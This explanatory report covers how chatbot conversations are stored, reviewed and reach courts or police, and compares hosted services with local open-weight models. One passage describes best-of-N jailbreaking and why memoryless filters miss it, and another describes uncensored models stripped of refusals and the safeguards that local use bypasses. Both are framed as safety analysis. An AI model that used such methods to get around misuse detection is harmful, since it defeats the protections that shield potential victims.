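# Legal exposure of chatbot conversations and the move to unmonitored AI models

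## What hosted chatbots record and what makes a model unmonitored

A hosted chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI chat service that runs on a company's servers. The user's message goes from a browser or app to those servers, where a model produces the reply, and the company ordinarily keeps a copy of both. A court, the police or an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain those copies, and the chance of that happening is the user's legal exposure.

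Several developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer is called a local model, and no provider receives the conversation. One hypothesis is that legal exposure, wider privacy fears and limits on what hosted chatbots will discuss together drive people to local models, or to anonymous or foreign services, where nobody watches for misuse. This hypothesis could be wrong, because users may not know about the legal exposure, may not care, or may react to it without switching.

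### One prompt through a hosted chatbot

Linking a chat to a person is usually easy. Suppose a parent in a custody dispute asks ChatGPT whether an old drinking problem could count against them. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the prompt and any attached file, along with the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the time, the browser and operating system, device identifiers, and a rough location inferred from the IP address. The account adds a name, contact details, a date of birth and, for subscribers, payment information. Staying signed out removes the account details but leaves the IP address and cookies. Since July 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, may also ask users to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

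According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved conversation remains in the account until the user deletes it. Deleting it removes it from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules the underlying copy for erasure within 30 days, except for text it has already separated from the account and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons, such as a court order that overrides deletion. Deleting a chat does not delete files the user saved separately.

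Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set different periods:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | As long as "reasonably necessary"; the user can delete it |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it | Up to 30 days |
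| Chat the user lets the company train on | A copy separated from the account can outlast deletion | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
| Chat that breaks the rules | No stated limit for banned content or accounts | Longer where security or abuse prevention calls for it | Up to 2 years for the text, 7 for the safety scores |

A temporary chat can remain on the company's systems after it disappears from the user's screen. ChatGPT leaves temporary chats out of the user's history, and OpenAI does not use them to train models, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary chats linked to the user's account for 72 hours, and human reviewers may still see them to protect Google, its users or the public.

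People can read these chats in some circumstances. OpenAI says authorized staff and contractors may open a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models, unless the user has opted out of that last use. Google has reviewers look at a subset of chats and unlinks them from the user's account before passing them to contractors, but the text itself can still identify the writer.

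In the broadest comparison of these terms, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford coded 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, while business customers are typically exempt. All six also appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. On de-identification, they cite press interviews in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta described routine access to identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the data.

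The study is based on companies' policies, so it can show what they allow themselves to do but not what they actually do. It had very little evidence about Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. Some of the terms have since changed, but companies still generally store chats by default. King and colleagues name civil litigation and government surveillance among the risks of keeping chats for so long.

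### Safeguards that need a stored chat and safeguards that do not

Besides training, companies have reason to keep chats because provider-side safeguards, which are anything a hosting company does against misuse, partly depend on stored chats.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent threats. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse requests that would help someone carry out violence. Automated systems then scan content and behavior using classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When a system flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, along with relevant patterns of behavior over time. They can ban the user, including from other accounts, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent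 and credible risk to others. Most cases end much earlier. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that ordinary violations usually lead to a warning or a blocked reply, and that the company may stop the user from sharing the chat.

Only some of this requires an archive:

| Safeguard | Needs a stored conversation? | Present with a local model? |
|---|---|---|
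| Trained refusals | No | Yes, unless someone has removed them |
| Automated check of a single exchange | No | Not by default |
| Scan of an uploaded image for child abuse material | No, though the provider keeps a flagged image | Not by default |
| Search for patterns across conversations | Yes | No |
| Human review | Yes | No |
| Warning or account ban | An account, and a flag from one of the checks above | No |
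| Referral to the police | Yes, in practice, and some way to identify the user | No |

Under an arrangement called zero data retention, approved business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can have their prompts and replies discarded after processing. Automated checks still run on each exchange as it passes, which is evidence that single-exchange checks can work without storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the one legal exception. The company must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for these customers.

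Such checks fail to catch misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts cannot detect the series. Espionage and data-extortion campaigns raise the same difficulty, because each separate step can look like routine work.

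In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days on its most capable models, even for organizations that previously had zero retention. The change didn't affect consumer accounts, whose chats Anthropic already stored. In August OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across exchanges and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Anthropic then announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, with the logs kept in the customer's own cloud storage. It gave eligible customers zero retention on the affected Fable models until the new system was ready.

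So the two companies agree that finding patterns requires stored text, and they have been working out who should hold it. Neither system helps the parent with the custody question, however. Anthropic built its system for enterprises, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. Providers search ordinary users' stored conversations for misuse, and a court can order them to hand over those same conversations.

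### The same prompt on a laptop

The parent could instead ask the question of an open-weight model downloaded through a program such as LM Studio, which is popular for this purpose. According to the privacy policy of LM Studio (2026), messages, chat histories and documents never leave the device when the model runs locally. The maker still receives data on model searches, downloads and update checks, and an update check includes an IP address and some details of the device. LM Studio also sells optional cloud features, and prompts sent through those do leave the device, so having the program installed doesn't guarantee that a given chat was local.

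When no provider is involved in the conversation, most of the earlier steps no longer apply. No company archives the chat, reviews it or sets a retention period, and no company can ban the user or call the police. The trained refusals remain because they are part of the model's parameters, but anyone can alter those parameters. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful or restricted requests, and a person who runs one at home runs it without the last safeguard in the table.

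Running a model locally removes the provider, but a chat can still leave traces on the user's device. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of what investigators can recover from three local-model programs, gives its highest score for forensic value to the complete, timestamped conversation logs that LM Studio saves in an ordinary folder on the user's disk. Ollama, another of the programs, keeps server logs that the user can delete or redirect. If a forensic examiner gets the parent's laptop, the question about drinking may well be on it.

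### Private and unmonitored are different properties

A chat is private to the extent that others cannot read it or connect it to the person who wrote it. A model is unmonitored when it runs where no one is both able and willing to detect misuse. Privacy and lack of monitoring can each occur without the other, but people often treat them as the same thing, probably because a local model offers both.

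A service can hide a user's identity and still refuse to help build a bomb. It can also screen each message automatically and then delete the text. Private Safety Processing goes further and is meant to let OpenAI act against a customer whose prompts its staff have never seen. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues more generally that encryption and secure hardware can support strong safety guardrails without routine human access to chats. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals and incidents. In an appeal, a reviewer cannot tell whether the system flagged a conversation by mistake unless the customer chooses to share it.

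A hosted service could also do the reverse, logging every prompt under the user's name but never checking any of them for misuse. That would be worse for everybody, because its users would face the full legal exposure and nobody would be looking for the dangerous ones.

Whether a model is unmonitored depends more on where it runs than on the model itself. The same open-weight model is monitored when a company hosts it behind classifiers, or when an employer runs it on an office server and reads the logs, but unmonitored on a private laptop. Other cases fall in between. OpenAI specifies in its developer documentation that businesses using its models under zero retention take on responsibility for their own users' conduct. How much monitoring happens beyond the automated checks then depends on how seriously those businesses take that responsibility.

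### Four reactions and a choice rule

A user who learns that chats can reach a court has four options. They can carry on as before. They can self-censor, which means staying on the service but asking less or in vaguer terms. They can stop using chatbots for that purpose and ask a lawyer, a friend or no one. Or they can move that use to another service, which is the only option that counts as displacement.

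People who switch providers may still be monitored. In 2025, a court order made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that paying customers of OpenAI's developer service might well switch to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect. Those customers could end up with another large company that runs classifiers and bans accounts. The hypothesis holds only if people move somewhere without monitoring.

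A simple rule describes when a user would go. Let *P* be the expected gain in privacy and *F* the gain in freedom, meaning answers that the current service refuses to give. Let *Q* be the loss in quality and *C* the cost of switching, such as new hardware, an evening of setup and a lost chat history. The user moves when

*P* + *F* > *Q* + *C*.

The privacy term is roughly the drop in the perceived chance of disclosure multiplied by the harm disclosure would do. In an invented example, if the parent puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the harm at $50,000, the expected loss is $5, and hardly anyone would install software and accept weaker answers to save that. If the other side's lawyer has already started asking about chat records, the parent might put the chance at 1 in 100. The expected loss is then $500, and a local model looks worthwhile, at least if the laptop itself doesn't become evidence.

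The rule uses the chance of disclosure as the user perceives it. A frightening news story can lead people to switch models even if the risk is the same as the week before, and a real risk has no effect if nobody has heard of it. The freedom term differs because a refusal is certain and immediate, whereas disclosure is unlikely and would come later. Content rules could therefore push people out even if legal exposure hardly does, which is a good reason not to count evidence for one effect as evidence for the other.

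The rule also applies to each conversation separately. The parent may keep asking ChatGPT about recipes and take only the custody question elsewhere, and usage statistics would still count them as an active ChatGPT user. Most of *C* applies only the first time someone moves a sensitive chat, so later ones are easier to move.

The rule probably overestimates how many people would actually switch to unmonitored models. It assumes that users weigh these things, but King and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, point out that most people never change their default settings. Someone who has not opened the privacy menu is unlikely to download a model.

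## How chatbot conversations reach courts and police

Lawyers and police can obtain a saved chat from the company that stores it or from the user's phone or laptop. The device is often the easier source. Washington Post reporters searched public records and local news for court cases that cited chatbot transcripts and found that many of the transcripts had come from users' devices, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

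These are the main routes in the United States. For requests to providers, the table gives OpenAI's rules.

| Route | Who can use it | What it takes | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery from the user | An opponent in a lawsuit | Relevance to the case and a proportionate burden | Yes, because the user has to produce the chats |
| Civil subpoena to the provider | A party to a lawsuit | Valid papers from a California court | Usually, before disclosure |
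| Subpoena, court order or warrant to the provider | Police and other agencies | A warrant for the text; a subpoena is enough for account details | Usually, unless the law forbids telling them |
| Search of the user's devices | Police | A warrant, or the user's consent | Usually |
| Emergency request to the provider | Police and other agencies | Danger of death or serious physical injury | Sometimes only afterwards |
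| The provider's own report | The provider | An imminent and credible risk to others, or apparent child sexual abuse material | No promise of notice |

### Lawsuits between private parties

In the discovery stage of a US civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other, including emails and chatbot conversations. In the custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer could ask for every ChatGPT conversation about alcohol.

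*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenager, identified in court filings as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. Defense lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In one, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A lawyer from one of the firms that represented him said the conversations did not affect the outcome.

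An opponent in a lawsuit can also seek chats from the chatbot company with a civil subpoena, a formal demand for records. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas from a state court and a federal court in California, or from elsewhere once a California court has adopted them. It asks for an identifier such as the account's email address, because a name, phone number or IP address may not be enough. It says it will notify the user before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate. If the account belongs to the other side in the lawsuit, OpenAI may refuse to produce anything until the lawyer has tried to get the chats from that person directly, so a subpoena to the provider is mostly a fallback in an ordinary dispute between two people.

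### Warrants, subpoenas and consent

OpenAI (2026) requires US police to have a subpoena, court order or equivalent to get account details such as a name or email address, and a search warrant to get the text of conversations. A judge grants a warrant only where there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the case is exceptional, for instance where telling the user might put someone in danger. If a gag order applies, it tells the user once the order expires. Anthropic also requires valid legal process and promises to notify users.

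Police who don't have a warrant yet can ask OpenAI to preserve a copy of an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. If the user deletes a chat during that time, the preserved copy remains.

Such requests normally start from a known account. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* mentions the first known federal warrant in which investigators started with the prompts and OpenAI had to find out who had typed them. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy, which asks the police for enough information to identify the account unambiguously. It also means searching many people's chats to find one person's. One known case is weak evidence of a trend, but this kind of search can include any user's stored chats, even if the police have no interest in that user.

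Police often need neither a warrant nor the company's help, because suspects agree to have their phones searched. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that "most people consent." In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, questioned a student suspected of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to a search of his phone. At about 3:47 on the morning the cars were damaged, he had asked ChatGPT whether there was any way "they" could know it was him. Police arrested him based on those messages. He pleaded guilty and received five years of probation.

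### Emergencies and reports that companies make themselves

When someone's life is in danger, police can ask OpenAI for data without a warrant. They have to describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for the normal process. OpenAI decides case by case. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

OpenAI also reports users to law enforcement without being asked. In May 2026, the FBI acted on a report from the company and alerted police in Palm Beach County, Florida, to a man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. The police identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts. They charged him over his messages to her and to the chatbot, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. In another case, the FBI passed an OpenAI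 report to the Brazilian authorities, and they arrested a man who had told the chatbot he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his 8-year-old son.

OpenAI has also faced criticism for reporting too little. It banned the account of the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the Canadian authorities, and chief executive Sam Altman later apologized. OpenAI has since promised to be more proactive, though it would not tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it has reported to the police. Anthropic's threshold is lower in one respect, since it also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI's promise to notify users of government demands doesn't cover reports that OpenAI makes itself.

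The large majority of reports concern child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for them (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*). Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known illegal ones (Anthropic, 2026). Most of Anthropic's reports therefore began with a file rather than with anything the user typed.

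### How often governments ask

Government requests are much rarer than reports to NCMEC, but they are growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026:

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For conversation text | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

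Requests for text nearly doubled between the last two periods. By OpenAI's figures, weekly users grew much more slowly, from 800 million in November 2025 to over a billion in the autumn of 2026, so requests per user have probably risen too.

Anthropic received far fewer requests. Between July and December 2025, the latest period for which it has published figures, it received 2 requests for text, covering 8 accounts, and complied with both. It also received 20 requests for account details, and disclosed data in response to 7 of them. It received no emergency requests.

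Waldvogel and De Vynck report that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. That matches the 84 accounts whose conversation text OpenAI handed over, but OpenAI also disclosed account details for 307 accounts in the same period. With 800 million weekly users, 84 accounts is about one in 9.5 million.

These tables leave out civil subpoenas, searches of users' own devices and the reports that companies make themselves. They are also vague about national security orders. Anthropic publishes those figures a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

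### New York Times v. OpenAI

The largest known demand for chats came from newspapers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted records of ChatGPT's output to find out how often it gave people newspaper text. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats.

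On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. Users' deleted and temporary chats therefore no longer disappeared within 30 days, though a preservation order doesn't give anyone access to the records.

In its objection that June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence for their theory about deletion. It said that it already kept tens of billions of conversations they could sample, and that obeying the order would take months of engineering. It also pointed out that the Times had admitted in court that its examples of copied articles did not reflect how an average person uses ChatGPT.

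According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to businesses with zero data retention, for which OpenAI had no data to preserve.

The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, and Wang confirmed the change in an order of October 9. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes that chats OpenAI had already saved remained available to the case, and that the company still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was still holding a limited set of chats from April to September of that year.

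The publishers also wanted to read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. OpenAI then tried to hand over only those that a search had connected with the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026.

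The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found Wang had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Wang had relied on the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order that restricts what the parties can do with the material. Stein also reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI keeps them in the normal course of business. A month later, Rakoff (2026) quoted that passage against a user of Claude in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*.

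OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, so a chat written and deleted in the summer of 2025 was subject to preservation but isn't in the sample. The sample also excludes customers of Enterprise, Edu and ChatGPT Business (formerly Team), as well as businesses that connect their own software. The publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants can read the sampled text under controls that limit copying and printing. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. In it, OpenAI also complains that the Times and Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million chats in a separate case.

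In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and told the parties to work out how to de-identify them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs date from before OpenAI added a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Together with the earlier order, this brings the total to 108 million conversations.

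By OpenAI's account, the sample has so far turned up very little copied text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the company argued that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. The narrower search OpenAI had proposed might have found the same 24 without exposing the other chats, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to run it, and they plainly don't. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for deleting ChatGPT logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. At the start of November the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge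 could decide the copyright questions without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

Some critics blame OpenAI for having so much data to hand over. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). OpenAI answered in its court papers that it stores conversations partly so that users can return to them, and that it deletes them when users ask. Kriger's criticism is stronger for chats that the company keeps for its own purposes.

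Outsiders can also read chats without a court order. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes the claim, which has not been proven. OpenAI's published terms mention contractors, so the case may depend on whether users understood and agreed to that.

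### Heppner, Warner and the question of privilege

Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. He knew of no earlier US case on the question.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defense. FBI agents searched his home in connection with his arrest in November 2025 and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, arguing that he had given Claude information from them, had created the documents in order to talk to them, and had later shared the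 contents with them.

In US law, attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three. Claude isn't a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges weren't confidential, because users of Claude accept a privacy policy that lets Anthropic train on their chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was less clear, but he had used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude tells users that it can't give formal legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. If Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege over it, as he would have by telling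 any other outsider.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect a lawyer's thinking. He rejected this claim too, because Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude and that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them. Rakoff said he disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which another judge in the same district had protected a litigant's communications without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed them.

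Rakoff left open what would happen if a lawyer told a client to use a chatbot. Claude "might arguably" then count as the lawyer's agent, much as an accountant can when a lawyer needs help understanding a client's finances. Rakoff based his confidentiality finding on Anthropic's general privacy policy, so the opinion doesn't settle whether the same finding would apply to a company whose contract with Anthropic has stricter terms.

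In the same month, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to help prepare and draft court filings. When the defendants found out, they asked the court to make Warner hand over all the AI logs and responses, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026). Patti held that the work-product doctrine protected both the queries and the replies (Cleary Gottlieb, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, 2026).

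The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Warner was in effect acting as the lawyer, so the chats contained a lawyer's preparation for the case, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for his chats. The federal rules for civil cases also expressly protect material that a party prepares for litigation. A litigant can usually show work product to an outsider without losing the protection, unless the outsider is likely to pass it on to the other side. Both rulings came from trial courts, so other courts don't have to follow them.

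Some commentators argue that typing into Claude is more like writing in an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make anything privileged either, and that every recognized privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, a point he took from an article by the legal scholar Ira Robbins. This reply supports denying privilege because no lawyer was involved, but it is weaker support for denying it because the conversation wasn't confidential. Lawyers and clients routinely exchange drafts through email and cloud services whose operators also reserve the right to answer legal demands, and that doesn't usually lead courts to treat the drafts as public. If a later court disagrees with part of *Heppner*, it will probably be the reasoning on confidentiality.

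For now, users have little legal protection. Altman wants the law to protect chats as it protects conversations with doctors and lawyers, but the evidence scholar Laura Abelson told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to find chats privileged without new rules. Heppner's trial ended in May 2026 with convictions for securities fraud and wire fraud, among other charges.

### Copies at home and the duty to keep them

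The FBI found Heppner's chats when it searched his home with a warrant, whose validity his lawyers never disputed. Anthropic did not give the chats to the government. The case is therefore weak evidence that storing chats with a provider is dangerous, even though Anthropic's privacy policy played a part in the ruling.

A local model would not have protected him. The agents would have taken the same documents and devices, perhaps with the extra logs that a program such as LM Studio saves to disk. His argument about confidentiality would have been stronger, because no company would have received the text. But he would still have consulted something that isn't a lawyer, without his lawyers' direction, and for Rakoff those two facts were enough to defeat both claims.

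The federal criminal rules let a defendant who has to exchange evidence with prosecutors withhold reports and notes made for the defense. Rakoff held that this exception did not apply to Heppner's documents, because the government had seized them in a search and never asked for them in discovery.

Deleting the files first could have made things worse. Anyone who expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence. If electronic records are lost because a party to a federal civil case didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

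The civil penalties apply only when nobody can restore or replace the lost material. A hosted chat may survive on the provider's servers, but a local chat often has no second copy, so a user who wipes it after a dispute has begun may be more exposed to penalties than one who deletes a ChatGPT conversation. Someone who routinely deleted chats before any lawsuit was foreseeable has not broken the duty to preserve evidence.

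A chat can also be evidence that someone deleted other records. In Michigan, a company sued a tire salesman who had left for a rival, alleging that he had solicited its customers. After several months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show openness. The search turned up a conversation in which the salesman, after the case had begun, asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier, even with a subpoena. The company argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck, the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and awarded the company attorneys' fees for the extra work this had caused.

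### The European Union and the United Kingdom

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland through an Irish company. OpenAI's policy requires Irish authorities to have an order authorized by a judge to obtain either account details or conversation text. Authorities elsewhere usually have to go through their governments to obtain Irish legal process, but OpenAI may sometimes answer a foreign order directly if Irish and EU law allow it. The emergency exception is the same as in the United States.

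The US company is responsible for British users. British police can request data through government channels or, under an agreement in force since 2022, send some orders directly to American providers.

Private lawsuits differ more, since most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, and a litigant generally has to ask the court for particular documents. In England and Wales, each side commonly has to disclose documents that hurt its own case, which could include a damaging chat. An American lawsuit can also reach users in Europe. OpenAI no longer has to preserve chats from the EEA, Switzerland or the UK for the Times case, but the exclusions it lists for the sample of 20 million chats are based on account type, not country.

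### Twelve cases in two years

In an August 2026 review for the Washington Post, Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is about one case for every 80 million people. The comparison is rough because it sets American court cases against users worldwide.

The true number is higher than 12. Police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they obtain, and a case that settles early may leave no public record of the chats that influenced it. OpenAI alone handed over conversation text in response to 62 government requests in the second half of 2025, about five times the Post's two-year total, and that count excludes chats found by searching phones and laptops.

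Even with a generous allowance for hidden cases, the chance that OpenAI gives an average user's chats to the police in a given half-year is very small, far below the 1 in 10,000 imagined earlier for the parent. But the parent isn't an average user. Once someone is in a lawsuit, the opponent can ask for the chats directly, as the defendants did with Warner, and the published counts don't include those requests.

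## What users know about the exposure and how they react

Legal exposure can only change the behavior of people who know about it, and most Americans apparently don't. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 US adults in June 2026 whether they knew six facts about how AI companies store, review and disclose chats. Only 25% knew that courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of the six facts. Even among active AI users, about a third knew none.

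DuckDuckGo has a product to promote, and the page that reports the results recommends its Duck.ai service, which gives people anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The company recruited respondents from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the answers, so the sample may differ from the country's population in education or income. The question about subpoenas from law enforcement was also loosely worded. OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives police the text of a chat, so a well-informed person could reasonably hesitate over the answer.

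The law firm Kolmogorov Law found higher awareness in October 2025. Half of the 1,000 chatbot users it surveyed did not know that a court could subpoena their ChatGPT conversations, according to KVIA's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*, an article that the firm wrote and a local television station published. Up to half, then, did know. Part of the gap arises because DuckDuckGo's 25% is a share of all adults, and only 49% of US adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If everyone who knew were a chatbot user, 25% of adults would be about half of users and the two surveys would agree. But some people who knew probably don't use chatbots, so differences in the questions or the samples probably explain the rest of the gap.

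Both figures are low compared with awareness of an earlier privacy scandal. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed mass surveillance of the internet. About 87% of American adults heard about the revelations, according to a press article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016).

People can also be suspicious without knowing the details. Only 14% of DuckDuckGo's respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 48% had no trust at all in the US government. Someone who assumes that chats will leak may be careful with them even without knowing that they can be subpoenaed.

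### Sensitive chats and the people users hide them from

People confide in chatbots even when they suspect the conversations won't stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Respondents on average doubted that their own chats would stay private, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist.

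Tran and colleagues describe this as a stark disconnect between concern and behavior, but the two may conflict less than they seem to. People tell doctors about medical history they consider sensitive because they want help, and chatbot users may be sharing sensitive information for the same reason.

Users may also be thinking of family and friends, rather than courts, when they judge how private a chatbot is. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't use chatbots for personal advice, some participants felt that a chatbot was more private than talking to a person. Some of them were not yet open about their identity. For someone in that position, the urgent risk is that a parent or friend finds out. Using a chatbot lowers that risk, but it also creates a record that a court could demand.

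Tran and colleagues also tested which kinds of sharing bother people. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios about sharing their ChatGPT conversations, which varied the recipient, purpose, country and safeguards. Ratings improved when the user had consented or when the chats were anonymized or stripped of identifying details. Whether the recipient was a government agency, a hospital or a big technology company made no detectable difference. This suggests people object more to losing control of their chats than to the government having them. However, the recipients did not include a court or an opponent's lawyer, and a survey of 300 people could miss a small difference.

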